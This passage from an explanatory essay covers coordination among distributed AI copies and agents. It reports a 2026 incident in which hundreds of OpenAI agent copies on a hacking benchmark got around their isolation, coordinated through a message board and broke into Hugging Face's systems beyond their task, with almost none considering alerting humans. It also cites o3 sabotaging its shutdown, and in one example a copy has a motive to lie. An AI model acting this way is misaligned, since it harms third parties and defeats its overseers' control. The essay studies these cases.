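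In the asteroid example, suppose the Moon voted "no" on whether the craft could stop the asteroid because an inspection there had found cracks in the craft's fuel tanks, and Mars voted "no" on whether the asteroid was a threat because it had measured the orbit from a better angle. Together, these findings suggest that the asteroid will miss and that the craft could not have deflected it anyway. A vote on the premises would still have accepted that the asteroid was a threat and that the craft could stop it, so the craft would have been sent.

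Sharing reasons does not always end disagreement, though. If the Earth site gives more weight to the craft and the Moon site gives more weight to its own survival, they will still need a rule for deciding what to do, even when they have the same findings. Rovane does not offer her account as a realistic model for very large groups. So pooling reasons suits an integrated agent, whose sites disagree only because their information or calculations are incomplete, while a federation resorts to voting when sharing reasons doesn't settle a disagreement.

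### From integrated agent to federation

Real systems can lie anywhere between the two, and they can be closely joined in one respect and loosely in another.

| | Integrated agent | Partly integrated | Federation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | One set for all parts | Common aims on some matters | Each part has its own |
| Information | All parts keep reconciling it | Parts exchange summaries | Each part shares what it chooses |
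| Overruling a part | Possible on any matter | Possible within limits | Only where the rules allow it |
| Refusing or leaving | No part has its own reasons to | A part may refuse some orders | Parts may refuse and may leave |

Only the first two rows belong to the definition of an integrated agent. The other two describe power, which can be misleading about whether a system is one agent. Tegmark's central AI could overrule its distant nodes by threatening them with an exploding star, but the nodes still had aims of their own. In the repair mission, neither site could overrule the other, yet they came close to being a single agent because they shared a goal and kept exchanging records.

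### Changing only the delay

Schwitzgebel and Nelson assume that signals cross the gaps in the ancillary system "without meaningful delay". Suppose we move Aleph farther away but keep the programs, the links' capacity and everyone's aims the same. Each robot forms ten judgements a second and sends them all to Aleph.

| Distance to Aleph | One-way delay | Judgements in transit from each robot | Earliest correction |
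|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 km | 0.01 s | 0.1 on average | 0.02 s |
| As far as the Moon from Earth | 1.3 s | 13 | 2.6 s |
| As far as Mars from Earth at most | 1,339 s | 13,390 | 44.6 min |

The robots keep the aims they share with Aleph even when messages are delayed. If they can revise their aims, however, the delay gives a change in one robot more time to spread to its neighbours before Aleph can respond.

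Reconciled information weakens first. At the greatest distance, Aleph's picture of the field is always more than 22 minutes old. But a long delay weakens only the connections that have to cross it, and the robots are still close to one another. If they can communicate directly, they can keep their own records consistent, and the system will tend to split into two pieces, Aleph and the group of robots on the surface. It will tend to split into 201 pieces, Aleph and each of the 200 robots, if the robots can communicate only through Aleph.

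Aleph's power to overrule a robot weakens too. Suppose Aleph's plan now has a strength of 5 against A1's 3.4. In low orbit, Aleph's plan wins. From the Moon's distance, it can arrive after the flower is in the bag, and then A1's plan wins because it was the only one there in time. The strengths still matter for choices that can wait, such as which field to harvest next month, and Aleph can still set limits in advance.

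Each choice has its own deadline, so as Aleph moves away, it loses control first of how a robot recovers from a stumble, then of which flower the robot visits next, and then of the robot's route for the day. Aleph loses each choice at a definite distance, but it loses them one at a time, so no single distance turns an integrated agent into a federation.

Distance doesn't determine whether a part can refuse an order. A robot with a point of view of its own could refuse even with Aleph overhead, while one without will carry out the order however late it arrives. Distance does affect how soon Aleph can respond to a refusal. From overhead, Aleph might send the rest of the platoon to stop the robot within a fraction of a second. With Aleph as far away as Mars can be, the robot would have about three quarters of an hour to get away or persuade the others to join it.

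## Copies of one mind that separate and then disagree

The robots might turn against Aleph even if each began as an exact copy of it. Something like this happens in Leckie's novels to Anaander Mianaai, the ruler of an empire, who has thousands of cloned bodies with linked brains. She has been the same person for three thousand years, but her bodies split into two factions, one of which opposes further conquest, and fight a secret war.

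Carl Shulman and the economist Robin Hanson have tried to work out how copies of one mind would behave. Both write about whole brain emulations, or "ems", which are programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do its work. Nobody has emulated a human brain yet, but AI programs are as easy to copy as ems would be, so an AI system could run a copy of one program at each of its sites. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects copies to share their motives and loyalties at first. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, points out that their experiences differ from the moment of copying.

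How far the copies drift apart depends on how much happens between synchronisations. Hanson expects a typical em to run a thousand times faster than a person. To an em on Mars running at that speed, a message from Earth would seem to take 2 to 15 days, and two to three weeks without contact would feel like 38 to 57 years. He thinks such speeds would strongly discourage space travel.

### What an exchange of memories can repair

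Suppose one copy runs on Earth and another on Mars, and once a month they exchange all their memories. The exchange should end any disagreement that arose only because they had seen different things, but other disagreements can remain.

Some aims refer to "me" or "here". If the original mind wanted to keep itself running, the copies on Earth and Mars both inherit that aim, but each applies it to itself. When only one spare reactor is left, both will want it, however much they know about each other. Changing the aim, for instance to keeping as many copies running as possible, would remove the conflict. Shulman gives a reason for doing this early. If A makes two copies, B and C, and cares about them equally, A will probably get more of what it wants if B and C also care equally about each other.

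Experience can change aims too. After years at the outpost, the Mars copy may care more about the people there than the original mind did. The Earth copy could see how this happened from the Mars copy's memories, but the two might still disagree. The Mars copy may not even notice that it has changed. Lila Garrott, reviewing *Ancillary Justice* in Strange Horizons, observes that the narrator becomes a profoundly different person after losing all but one of her bodies, and misses this because her memories are continuous. A better check than the Mars copy's own memories would be to start up a copy saved before the separation, ask both copies the same questions and compare their answers.

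If each copy has promised the last drill head to a different customer, exchanging memories reveals the conflict but releases neither copy from its promise. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that closely related copies might share responsibilities, much as we hold people responsible for what they did earlier in life. Under that rule, both promises would bind both copies, and the copies would share responsibility for breaking one. It would be safer to divide the drill heads between the copies before they separate, or to let only one copy promise them.

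If somebody has tampered with one copy, exchanging memories can spread the damage to the others. A false memory planted in the copy on Mars would reach the copy on Earth at the next synchronisation. The copies would have to check their memories against something the intruder could not alter, such as a backup or an instrument's own log.

Honest memories can also be hard to combine. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that there may be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different tasks. The copy that is best on average may be worse at each task than the copy that specialized in it. Work on AI by Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues in 2022 is somewhat encouraging. They trained several versions of one model further and averaged their internal numbers, and the resulting model was often more accurate than the best single version. But all the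 versions had been trained on the same task. Copies can easily combine written records, though they lose whatever they didn't write down.

### A pump that may be beyond repair

Disagreement caused by different evidence is the easiest kind to resolve, but it can do permanent damage before it is resolved. Suppose the Mars copy is considering dismantling an old pump for parts, which can't be undone. This gains the outpost 10 if the pump is beyond repair and loses it 10 if the pump could have been repaired, so it makes sense only if the probability that the pump is beyond repair is above 0.5.

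At the last synchronisation, both copies thought the odds were even. The Mars copy has since found cracks that are four times as likely in a pump that is beyond repair as in one that is not. The Earth copy has tested a pump of the same design, with a result nine times as likely if the one on Mars can be repaired. The findings are independent, meaning that for anyone who knew the pump's true condition, neither would make the other more or less likely. To pool them, one multiplies the odds:

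$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{4}{1} \times \frac{1}{9} = \frac{4}{9}$$

| Evidence | Odds that the pump is beyond repair | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mars copy's alone | 4 to 1 | 0.8 |
| Earth copy's alone | 1 to 9 | 0.1 |
| Both | 4 to 9 | 4/13, or about 0.31 |

The Mars copy expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6, so it takes the pump apart. Neither copy reasoned incorrectly, but with the pooled evidence the Mars copy would have expected to lose about 3.8.

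Averaging the two probabilities would be an unreliable way to pool them. If the copies started from even odds and each found separate evidence of 4 to 1 that the pump was beyond repair, both would hold 0.8, and so would their average, but the pooled odds would be 16 to 1, or 0.94. If both had relied on the same inspection, however, 0.8 would be correct. The copies therefore need to know which observations each figure is based on. They have an advantage over two human colleagues, because each knows what the other believed at the last synchronisation and can calculate from a new figure how strong the new evidence was.

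The Mars copy could also have waited. Suppose it knew that Earth was running a test that gives the right answer nine times out of ten. Given the Mars copy's starting probability of 0.8, the chance that the test will favour repair is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.26. If it does, the Mars copy avoids an expected loss of 3.8, so waiting is worth 0.26 × 3.8, or about 1. If the delay harms the outpost by more than that, the copy should take the pump apart now, even though the Earth copy may have better information.

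### Aumann's theorem and its conditions

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same probabilities and revise them correctly in light of their evidence cannot "agree to disagree". If their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

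The proof uses the set of all situations that remain possible given the two copies' common knowledge. If it is common knowledge that the Mars copy assigns the claim a probability of 0.8, then the Mars copy would assign 0.8 in every situation in the set, whatever it had seen. The claim's probability across the whole set must therefore be 0.8. If the Earth copy's figure of 0.1 were also common knowledge, the same reasoning would make that probability 0.1, which is a contradiction.

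Aumann's theorem doesn't cover how the figures become common knowledge. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two people who take turns announcing their probabilities, and revise them after each announcement, will agree after finitely many steps if the number of possible observations is finite. In the pump example, one announcement each is enough, because each copy can then work out what the other saw and move to 4/13.

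The copies can also agree on a poor answer. Suppose two copies each toss a coin, see only their own result, and estimate the probability that the coins match. Both announce 0.5, so they agree immediately, and repeating their estimates would teach them nothing. If each reported its coin instead, both would know for certain whether the coins match.

In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that people with the same starting probabilities can very probably bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε<sup>2</sup> bits, however much evidence they have. To get within 0.1, about a hundred bits would be enough. If the copies had to send each bit in reply to the last, a hundred crossings between Earth and Mars would take 5 to 37 hours. Photographs of the cracks would arrive after a single crossing, so over long distances it is usually better to send the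 evidence than to exchange opinions about it.

Delay also undermines the theorem's main condition. While the figure of 0.8 is travelling to Earth, the Mars copy may inspect the pump again and revise its estimate. As long as evidence keeps arriving, the copies can at best agree on what followed from the evidence they both had at an earlier time. If the link may also lose messages, even an old figure cannot become common knowledge, as the two generals problem shows.

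If the copies' aims diverge, they can disagree about what to do even when they agree about the facts. Suppose both accept a probability of 4/13 (about 0.31), but the Mars copy now values the components at 30 instead of 10. It will take the pump apart at any probability above 0.25, while the Earth copy, whose aims have not changed, would leave the pump alone. The Mars copy also has a reason to lie about the cracks. If it reported evidence of 20 to 1, the Earth copy would calculate a pooled probability of 0.69 and approve. Once the Earth copy suspects this, it can no longer assume that the Mars copy's reports are honest, and exchanging opinions may stop bringing the two closer to agreement.

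### One policy chosen before separating

Copies that can't confer in time may still act together if they follow a policy chosen before they separated. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, gives them a reason to keep to that policy. Under most decision theories, an agent revises its beliefs and then takes the action that looks best. An updateless agent identifies the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything, then takes the action that policy prescribes for what it has now observed.

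Suppose the one spare heater will turn out to be at the warmer site, where it is worth 2, while at the colder site it would be worth 10. Before separating, each copy is equally likely to end up at either site, and each cares only about itself. Each can expect 5 if the policy is to send the heater to the colder site and 1 if the policy is to keep it, so both prefer to send it. But the copy that finds itself at the warmer site would lose 2 by sending the heater and gain nothing. An ordinary self-interested agent would keep it, while an updateless one would send it.

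Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, reaches similar results by treating a decision as the output of a mathematical function that several systems may compute. An agent chooses the output with the best consequences, counting its effects everywhere the function determines what happens.

Suppose each copy has a battery that fits the other's equipment better, so it is worth 1 to its holder and 3 to the other copy. Each must decide whether to give its battery away before hearing from the other. If both give, each gets 3, and if both keep, each gets 1. If only one gives, it gets nothing and the other gets 4. Functional decision theory recommends giving, because exact copies in the same situation will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each. The copies don't need to exchange messages, because each can predict the other's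 choice by working out its own. Causal decision theory, a standard alternative, recommends keeping the battery, because one copy's choice has no effect on the other's and keeping adds 1 whatever the other does.

Now suppose the copies have begun to diverge. Let *q* be the probability that the other copy still chooses by the same calculation. Otherwise, its choice is independent. Giving the battery away costs 1 and brings in 3 with probability *q*, so it is the better choice when

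$$3q > 1$$

So the copies can diverge a good deal before cooperation stops being worthwhile. But if the battery were worth only 1.1 to the other copy, *q* would have to be above 0.9.

Nobody has a good way to measure *q*. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they lack a full account of what would follow if a function had a different output. William MacAskill objected in 2019 that there may be no fact about whether two machines compute the same function. For example, whether a mark on a calculator's display means "minus" depends on how people read it. This objection hardly matters for exact copies with the same inputs, but becomes more important as the copies diverge.

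Copies at different sites always receive somewhat different inputs, and a policy has to allow for this. Dai revised his theory in 2010 after noticing a problem with how it handled such copies. In his example, two copies, numbered 1 and 2, each choose A or B and win only if they choose differently. If each copy considers only what to do given its own number, A and B look equally good, and both may choose A. In the revised theory, each copy selects a complete policy, such as "1 chooses A and 2 chooses B". The repair mission needed such a policy, with a tie-break, to stop the hub and the outpost from both launching.

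A complete policy can also specify when to wait. Suppose the copies foresaw the question about the pump and knew that an inspection on Mars would be right four times in five and a test on Earth nine times in ten. A policy of taking the pump apart as soon as the inspection looks bad is worth 3 on average. A policy of following Earth's test is worth 4, minus whatever is lost by waiting. If that loss is less than 1, the Mars copy would leave the pump alone until it heard from Earth, even after finding the cracks.

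Copies that have learned different things may disagree about what their shared policy implies for a problem nobody foresaw. The policy may also rest on beliefs that turn out to be badly wrong. But a copy that departs from it because of evidence the other lacks can spoil the plan, as in the repair mission.

Changed aims are a more basic problem. If the copy at the warmer site no longer cares about what it would have wanted before the separation, its present aims give it no reason to send the heater. Updateless decision theory explains how to pursue a set of aims, but it gives no reason to serve aims one no longer has. It also cannot protect the policy from an intruder who rewrites it.

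### Authority, votes and time limits

The designers could give one copy authority over the others, so that the copies don't have to reason alike. No copy has a better claim than another to be the original, so the rule has to assign authority by site or by subject. For a question of fact that can wait, such as the state of the pump, authority should go to whichever copy usually has the better evidence. But if the copy in charge has changed its aims or an intruder has altered it, the others will carry out its bad decisions.

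Hanson thinks that strong rulers would be more feasible among ems than among people. A ruler could run faster than its subjects and fill positions of trust with its own short-lived copies. It could also reassure them with what he calls a "safe". The ruler and a doubtful subject each put a temporary copy of themselves inside. The ruler's copy explains the secret reasons for a decision, the subject's copy judges them, and only one bit comes out, for instance "yes, you would agree". The subject learns what it would have concluded, but not the secret. Similarly, the mind on Earth could keep a saved copy of itself on Mars, so that the mind on Mars could try to convince that copy without waiting for a signal. But the saved copy would know only what the mind on Earth knew at the last update.

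Voting protects better against a single bad copy, since two sound ones can outvote it. However, it gives each copy an equal vote even when several rely on the same evidence. Suppose three copies on Mars have read the same inspection report and put the probability at 0.8, while the one copy on Earth puts it at 0.1. The vote is three to one for taking the pump apart, although the pooled evidence still gives odds of only 4 to 9.

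Shulman prefers to prevent copies from diverging. The members of what he calls a superorganism would agree to be deleted after a limited time, and a fresh copy of the same saved state would replace each of them. The group could test a saved state's loyalty before using it, by staging situations and inspecting the software. It could also save a new state after a copy had learned something useful, so later copies would not have to learn it again.

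Many of Hanson's ems would likewise be "spurs", copies that start work in the morning and finish by the end of the day. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three but gives up the chance to learn from their tasks. On Mars, a spur running a thousand times faster than a person would get through a day in 86 seconds, while an answer from Earth takes at least 6 minutes, so the spur would end before it could read a reply to its own question. A later copy from the same saved state could use the answer if the spur had left a note of what it had asked, though a false note would survive in the same way.

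Hanson doubts that keeping copies alike is worthwhile. On Overcoming Bias, he argues that a group that allows only brief copies of a single em will innovate much less. In larger groups, he expects values to change as members adapt to local conditions, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. Even copies with identical values may coordinate poorly. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the benefits, especially since copies could agree to the terms of their lives before anyone creates them. This approach suits copies that expect to end up with different aims. But someone has to enforce the agreement after the copies are made, and between planets enforcement is delayed by at least the time a signal takes to travel one way.

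| Arrangement | If the copies have different evidence | If one copy's aims have changed | Must the copies hear from each other first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy fixed in advance | Works for situations they foresaw | That copy may abandon the policy | No, unless the policy calls for it |
| One copy has authority | Best if that copy has the better evidence | Fails if it is the copy in charge | Yes, for each new order |
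| Vote | May count the same evidence many times | The others can outvote it | Yes |
| Time limit | Loses whatever a copy did not write down | A fresh copy replaces it | No |

Shulman also considers two groups of copies that distrust each other but want to enforce a treaty. They could send teams of inspectors that include copies from both sides. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently, and the teams would be limited to short, public messages, which would leave little room for codes. Regularly returning the inspectors to a saved state would stop them from taking home military secrets. He thinks such arrangements, carried far enough, could join many groups into a singleton, but only if this happened before the groups spread too far through space for it to be feasible.

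### Copies made to gain votes

A copy that expects to lose a vote could try to win it by making more copies. *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong post about democracy among ems, asked what would happen to "one person, one vote" if people could be copied repeatedly. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that software can multiply as fast as the hardware for it, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of a lifetime. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the voting rule or regulate the production of minds. They add that the law might limit the political power of illegally made copies to discourage people from making them.

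Suppose Earth has three copies with a vote each and Mars has two. The night before a vote, the copies on Mars make ten more, and Mars wins twelve to three. One commenter on *Ideas wanted* proposed that copies should share the vote of the mind they came from. The twelve copies on Mars would have a sixth of a vote each, and Earth would still win three to two. Another commenter asked what would happen if property and welfare payments were divided the same way among someone's hundred copies, because a hundredth share might be too little to live on. A copy that later formed its own views would also have only a fraction of a vote.

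Other commenters suggested giving new copies a vote only once they had diverged from the original, much as children have to wait until they are 18. One objected that any required percentage of divergence would be too easy to fake. The copies could differ in their taste in music and still vote the same way. The rule would also work against a system that is trying to remain a single agent, because it would reward copies for diverging.

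A more ambitious idea was to build a representative from memories that all the voters contribute, with duplicates removed. Somebody who made a thousand copies would gain almost nothing, because they would all contribute nearly the same memories. The copies should have treated the inspection report on the pump the same way, as one piece of evidence no matter how many of them had read it. But the idea would require a way to merge memories from different minds, which may be harder than merging copies of one mind.

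Differences in speed further complicate counting votes. An em running at ten times human speed would live through 40 years of its own time during a four-year term of office. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible, although it would require intrusive monitoring. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so ten ems at normal speed would cost about as much as one em running ten times faster, and would have the same voting power. Splitting a fixed budget among more copies would then gain no extra votes, but anyone who could afford more hardware could buy more votes.

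A simpler option for a system on three worlds is to give each site a fixed number of votes, however many copies it runs. Someone still has to control the list of voters. In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur showed that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, one participant in a network can nearly always pose as many, which he called a Sybil attack. The copies at each site also have to decide among themselves how to cast its votes. Hanson expects that "clans", his word for all the copies of one person, would try to stay united by keeping their members from arguing or competing, and that they would bond better if the members avoided meeting each other.

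## The July 2026 intrusion by AI agents and the question of which AI acted

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents, nearly all of them copies of one OpenAI model, took part in an attack on the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started the agents as separate test runs and meant to keep them apart. But they found a way to leave messages for one another, and within a day some of them were assigning work to others, although nobody had appointed a leader.

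The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. Two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. There was far too much for them to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose copies had also taken part in the attack. METR warns that the summaries may make the agents look better coordinated than they were.

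### How the plan arose

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

On the evening of 8 July, one of the agents, PHASEONE10841, set up a message board and asked for ideas there. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. There had been such boards before, and in its technical report, OpenAI traces unexpected communication among its agents back to May.

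The agents soon worked out the data they were supposed to bring back. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the data in the wrong way. They had all taken this idea from the same paper about the test. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they could have passed by submitting what they had. As in the repair mission, a shared error kept the agents' plans compatible, but here it led hundreds of them to work together for days on a problem that didn't exist.

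No single agent proposed the attack on Hugging Face. On 9 July PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset there that might be useful and asked on the board about access. Agent 38148c took up the search the next day, and early on 11 July it found a way to read files it had no right to see. A second agent confirmed the result. A third, MARB051, announced it and set up a place on the board to organise the work. Hundreds of agents then switched to the attack, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. That afternoon JAN183411 got further into the company's systems and became one of the main coordinators.

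### How agents joined or declined

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. METR had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer | 97 |
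| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Access that would be useful to everyone | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting a target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't check the labels in detail. If they are roughly right, three quarters of these agents joined without citing an assignment, so the attack did not depend mainly on orders.

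Agents rarely refused. One judged the activity malicious and did not take part. Another took part but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and one continued because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

### Whether any agent could bind the others

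The agent closest to being a leader arrived about ten hours after the first message. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger compute budget, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and let it take over. This successor sent hundreds of assignments, accounting for nearly 20 per cent of all assignments on the board on 9 July and about 5 per cent by 11 July. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with the successor. The successor assigned some of the work for the attack on Hugging Face but did not lead the attack.

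Nobody had given the successor authority. Agents may have accepted its assignments because the work seemed useful to them. Alternatively, one researcher suggested to METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

The agents also developed rules for holding and vetoing actions. One of them considered e-mailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. 38148c, the same agent that had found the way into Hugging Face, vetoed the e-mail as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The first agent dropped the idea, so the veto was binding on at least that agent.

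Other holds and vetoes had less effect, since they worked only if other agents saw them in time and chose to respect them. One agent complained that somebody had changed a shared file despite its order to hold. Another announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

Promises worked in a similar way. Recruiters asked agents to run experiments that would probably ruin their tasks but produce information for the other agents. KAM1196A agreed to run one, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word and pointed out that KAM1196A had already lost its chance of a good score. KAM1196A then decided to go ahead, although METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment. However, the agent that had invented one kind of experiment called off its attempt minutes before finishing because the risk to its task was too great.

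At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. METR doesn't know why. They included all eleven agents that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack, and activity then fell sharply. This drop doesn't establish that the other agents depended on the coordinators, because many ordinary participants stopped at the same moment. The remaining agents also had less reason to continue, since the attack had not revealed how the scorer worked. On 13 July another agent was coordinating work on the board.

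### Isolation instead of distance

The case only partly resembles a system spread over several worlds. OpenAI had intended to isolate these agents from one another, and they overcame this with messages that others read at irregular times. The longest waits came from the readers, which might be busy, reset to an earlier state, or out of budget. The hub on Earth can calculate the earliest time that Mars could reply, but an agent on the board had no such minimum, so it could not easily tell whether silence meant consent or absence. A 40-second limit for objections would be useless between Earth and Mars.

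The board was also a single record that all its users could read, whereas sites on different worlds have to keep separate records and reconcile them. The intrusion therefore provides little evidence about how large a delay ratio a system can tolerate.

The intrusion provides more evidence about copies. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes on the board, about five hours apart. Agents often understood messages that seemed to lack enough context, and METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar tasks. Copies that think alike need fewer messages to coordinate, but they are also more likely to make the same mistake, as they did about the scorer.

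The agents' aims overlapped, but each agent had its own task to pass. They rarely made explicit trades, and METR noticed no free-riding on the shared work. The group was more unified than a federation of bargaining agents but less unified than a single integrated agent.

### A system with a lead agent

Developers usually build groups of agents with one agent in charge. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent reads a question, writes a plan and starts several subagents, giving each a goal and limits. The subagents search at the same time and report back. The lead then decides whether to continue or write the answer. On Anthropic's own test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone. Such systems used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat.

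Here the lead agent has authority and the subagents have discretion. In the version Anthropic described, the lead waited for each group of subagents to finish and could not redirect them while they worked. Changing the lead's plan would change what all the subagents did next. On the ExploitGym board, if one coordinator's plan had changed, the others could still have handed out different work.

A named lead does not always have much control over the result. METR's investigators were in charge of their own analysis agents, which often managed large trees of subagents. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had to accept much of the work without checking it. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the agents had a good deal of the real authority even though the investigators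 had all the formal authority.

### Experiments on agreement

In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli published an experiment testing whether language models can agree without a leader. Pairs of agents, drawn at random from a group, each chose a name from a list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds and had no information that it belonged to a larger group. Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten names settled on a single one, and groups of up to 200 also formed conventions. A small minority that kept choosing a different name could sometimes overturn a convention, but the size it needed depended heavily on the model.

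Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia told each agent which of two arbitrary opinions the others held and let it choose again. Agents tended to follow the majority, but less strongly as the group grew, and above a certain size the group no longer reached agreement in practice. This maximum size was much larger for more capable models.

In 2026, Frédéric Berdoz, Leonardo Rugli and Roger Wattenhofer set a harder task, in which agents had to agree on a number by exchanging messages in rounds. In some runs, a few agents worked against the rest. The honest agents had no preference about the number, and every message arrived on time. Even when all the agents were honest, they did not agree reliably, and larger groups did worse. Most failures came from running out of time or getting stuck, and few from settling on a bad value.

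These experiments suggest that language models can drift into a common habit more easily than they can complete a procedure that requires a definite answer from everyone. The attack on Hugging Face required only a common habit, because each agent could join at any time and the work continued even if some never did. If the agents had had to make a single decision that none of them would contradict, such as where to send the only spare reactor, they would have needed something like the voting protocols.

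### What "the AI" could refer to

At first Hugging Face knew only that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it, not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI then attributed the incident to a combination of its models. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report, still used the singular "the agent" when describing what it had been trying to do, as quoted by Fortune (2026). METR later counted about 700 participants. These accounts differ partly because the victim saw a single campaign, while the investigators saw who had carried it out.

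Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, discusses this difficulty in his 2025 essay *The Pando Problem*. Pando is a grove of aspens in Utah with about 47,000 trunks and one root system, so it can be counted as a forest or as a single organism. Kulveit argues that our idea of an individual comes from animals like ourselves, in which one body has one memory and one set of aims. In AI systems these don't always go together, so the number of individuals can depend on which of them we count.

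| What counts as the AI | How many attacked Hugging Face | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Two known models | The same weights ran many agents that never saw the board |
| Running instance | About 700 | No instance carried out the attack alone |
| Persona | Unclear | Nobody has a settled way to count personas |
| Whole group | One | Its members kept changing |

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the weights of an internal research model, and about 5 per cent on those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The weights are the natural thing to correct, because retraining them would change every future copy. But the public also used GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR used it to investigate the attack. The shared weights seem relevant, but it would be odd to conclude from them that the model METR used and the agents in the attack were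 the same AI.

A running instance has its own task, budget and record of events. METR found that a name on the board usually referred to one instance, so it could trace who had written what. The instance is the best level for reconstructing events, but it is less useful for explaining them because several agents contributed. PHASEONE10841 first asked about the restricted dataset, 38148c found the way in, and other agents did most of the rest. A reset could also return an instance's memory to an earlier state while its messages stayed on the board, so part of what it had known was then stored outside it.

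A persona is the character a model presents, such as a helpful assistant. Many instances can have the same persona, and the same weights can produce different ones. A shared disposition to help their peers might explain why so many agents joined. But the names the agents chose don't show that they shared this disposition, because they took most of the names from their tasks.

The group is one actor in the sense that it did what no member did alone. It would be a group agent by List's definition if it had aims of its own and acted on them. The causal test is whether the group's behaviour would change if its actions had different effects. If all the agents had learned that nobody would read their transcripts, they would probably have abandoned the project. But each agent would probably have done the same separately, so this experiment could not show whether there was one agent or 700.

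### What the models take themselves to be

What an AI system considers part of itself may affect what it does. In *The Artificial Self* (2026), Raymond Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues argue that an AI could coherently identify with its instance, its weights or its persona, and that each choice brings different incentives. In their experiments, changing what a model identified with sometimes changed its behaviour as much as changing its goals did. They also found that an interviewer's expectations influenced what models said about themselves, so asking a model which of the three it is would be unreliable.

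Experiments on shutdown gave similar results. *How to Count AIs*, a law article by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, reports tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that this computer held their only copy. This suggests that some models treat the survival of other copies as relevant, although the warning may also have hinted that they ought to care about surviving.

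The sacrifices on the board are harder to interpret. An agent that gave up its own task for the others might have identified with the group. But many volunteers believed they had already lost any chance of a good score, and if so, they had little to lose by helping. Agents that still had something to lose provide stronger evidence. One hesitated because it had a very large budget left, but agreed after others pressed it. However, it too thought its score was probably lost.

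### Thin and thick identification

Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to act without first settling what an AI is. They distinguish two tasks. Thin identification connects an AI's action to a human or company that may be responsible for it. Thick identification picks out the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that the law can give it a reason to behave differently.

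Arbel and colleagues open with a story in which a household's assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to improve the internet connection, and the copies consult other companies' models. Months later the FBI arrives because something in the group has used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. Thin identification would find that program's user or maker. Arbel and colleagues argue that finding this person or company is often not enough, because even careful people can't foresee or watch every choice their AI agents make.

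They use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why thick identification is needed. Whenever either twin does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are satisfied as long as one of them succeeds, Anna may confess to what Betty did so that Betty can carry on. The law then has to treat them as one agent and penalise both. The right number of agents to count therefore depends on how the goals of the bodies or programs are connected, not on how many bodies or programs there are.

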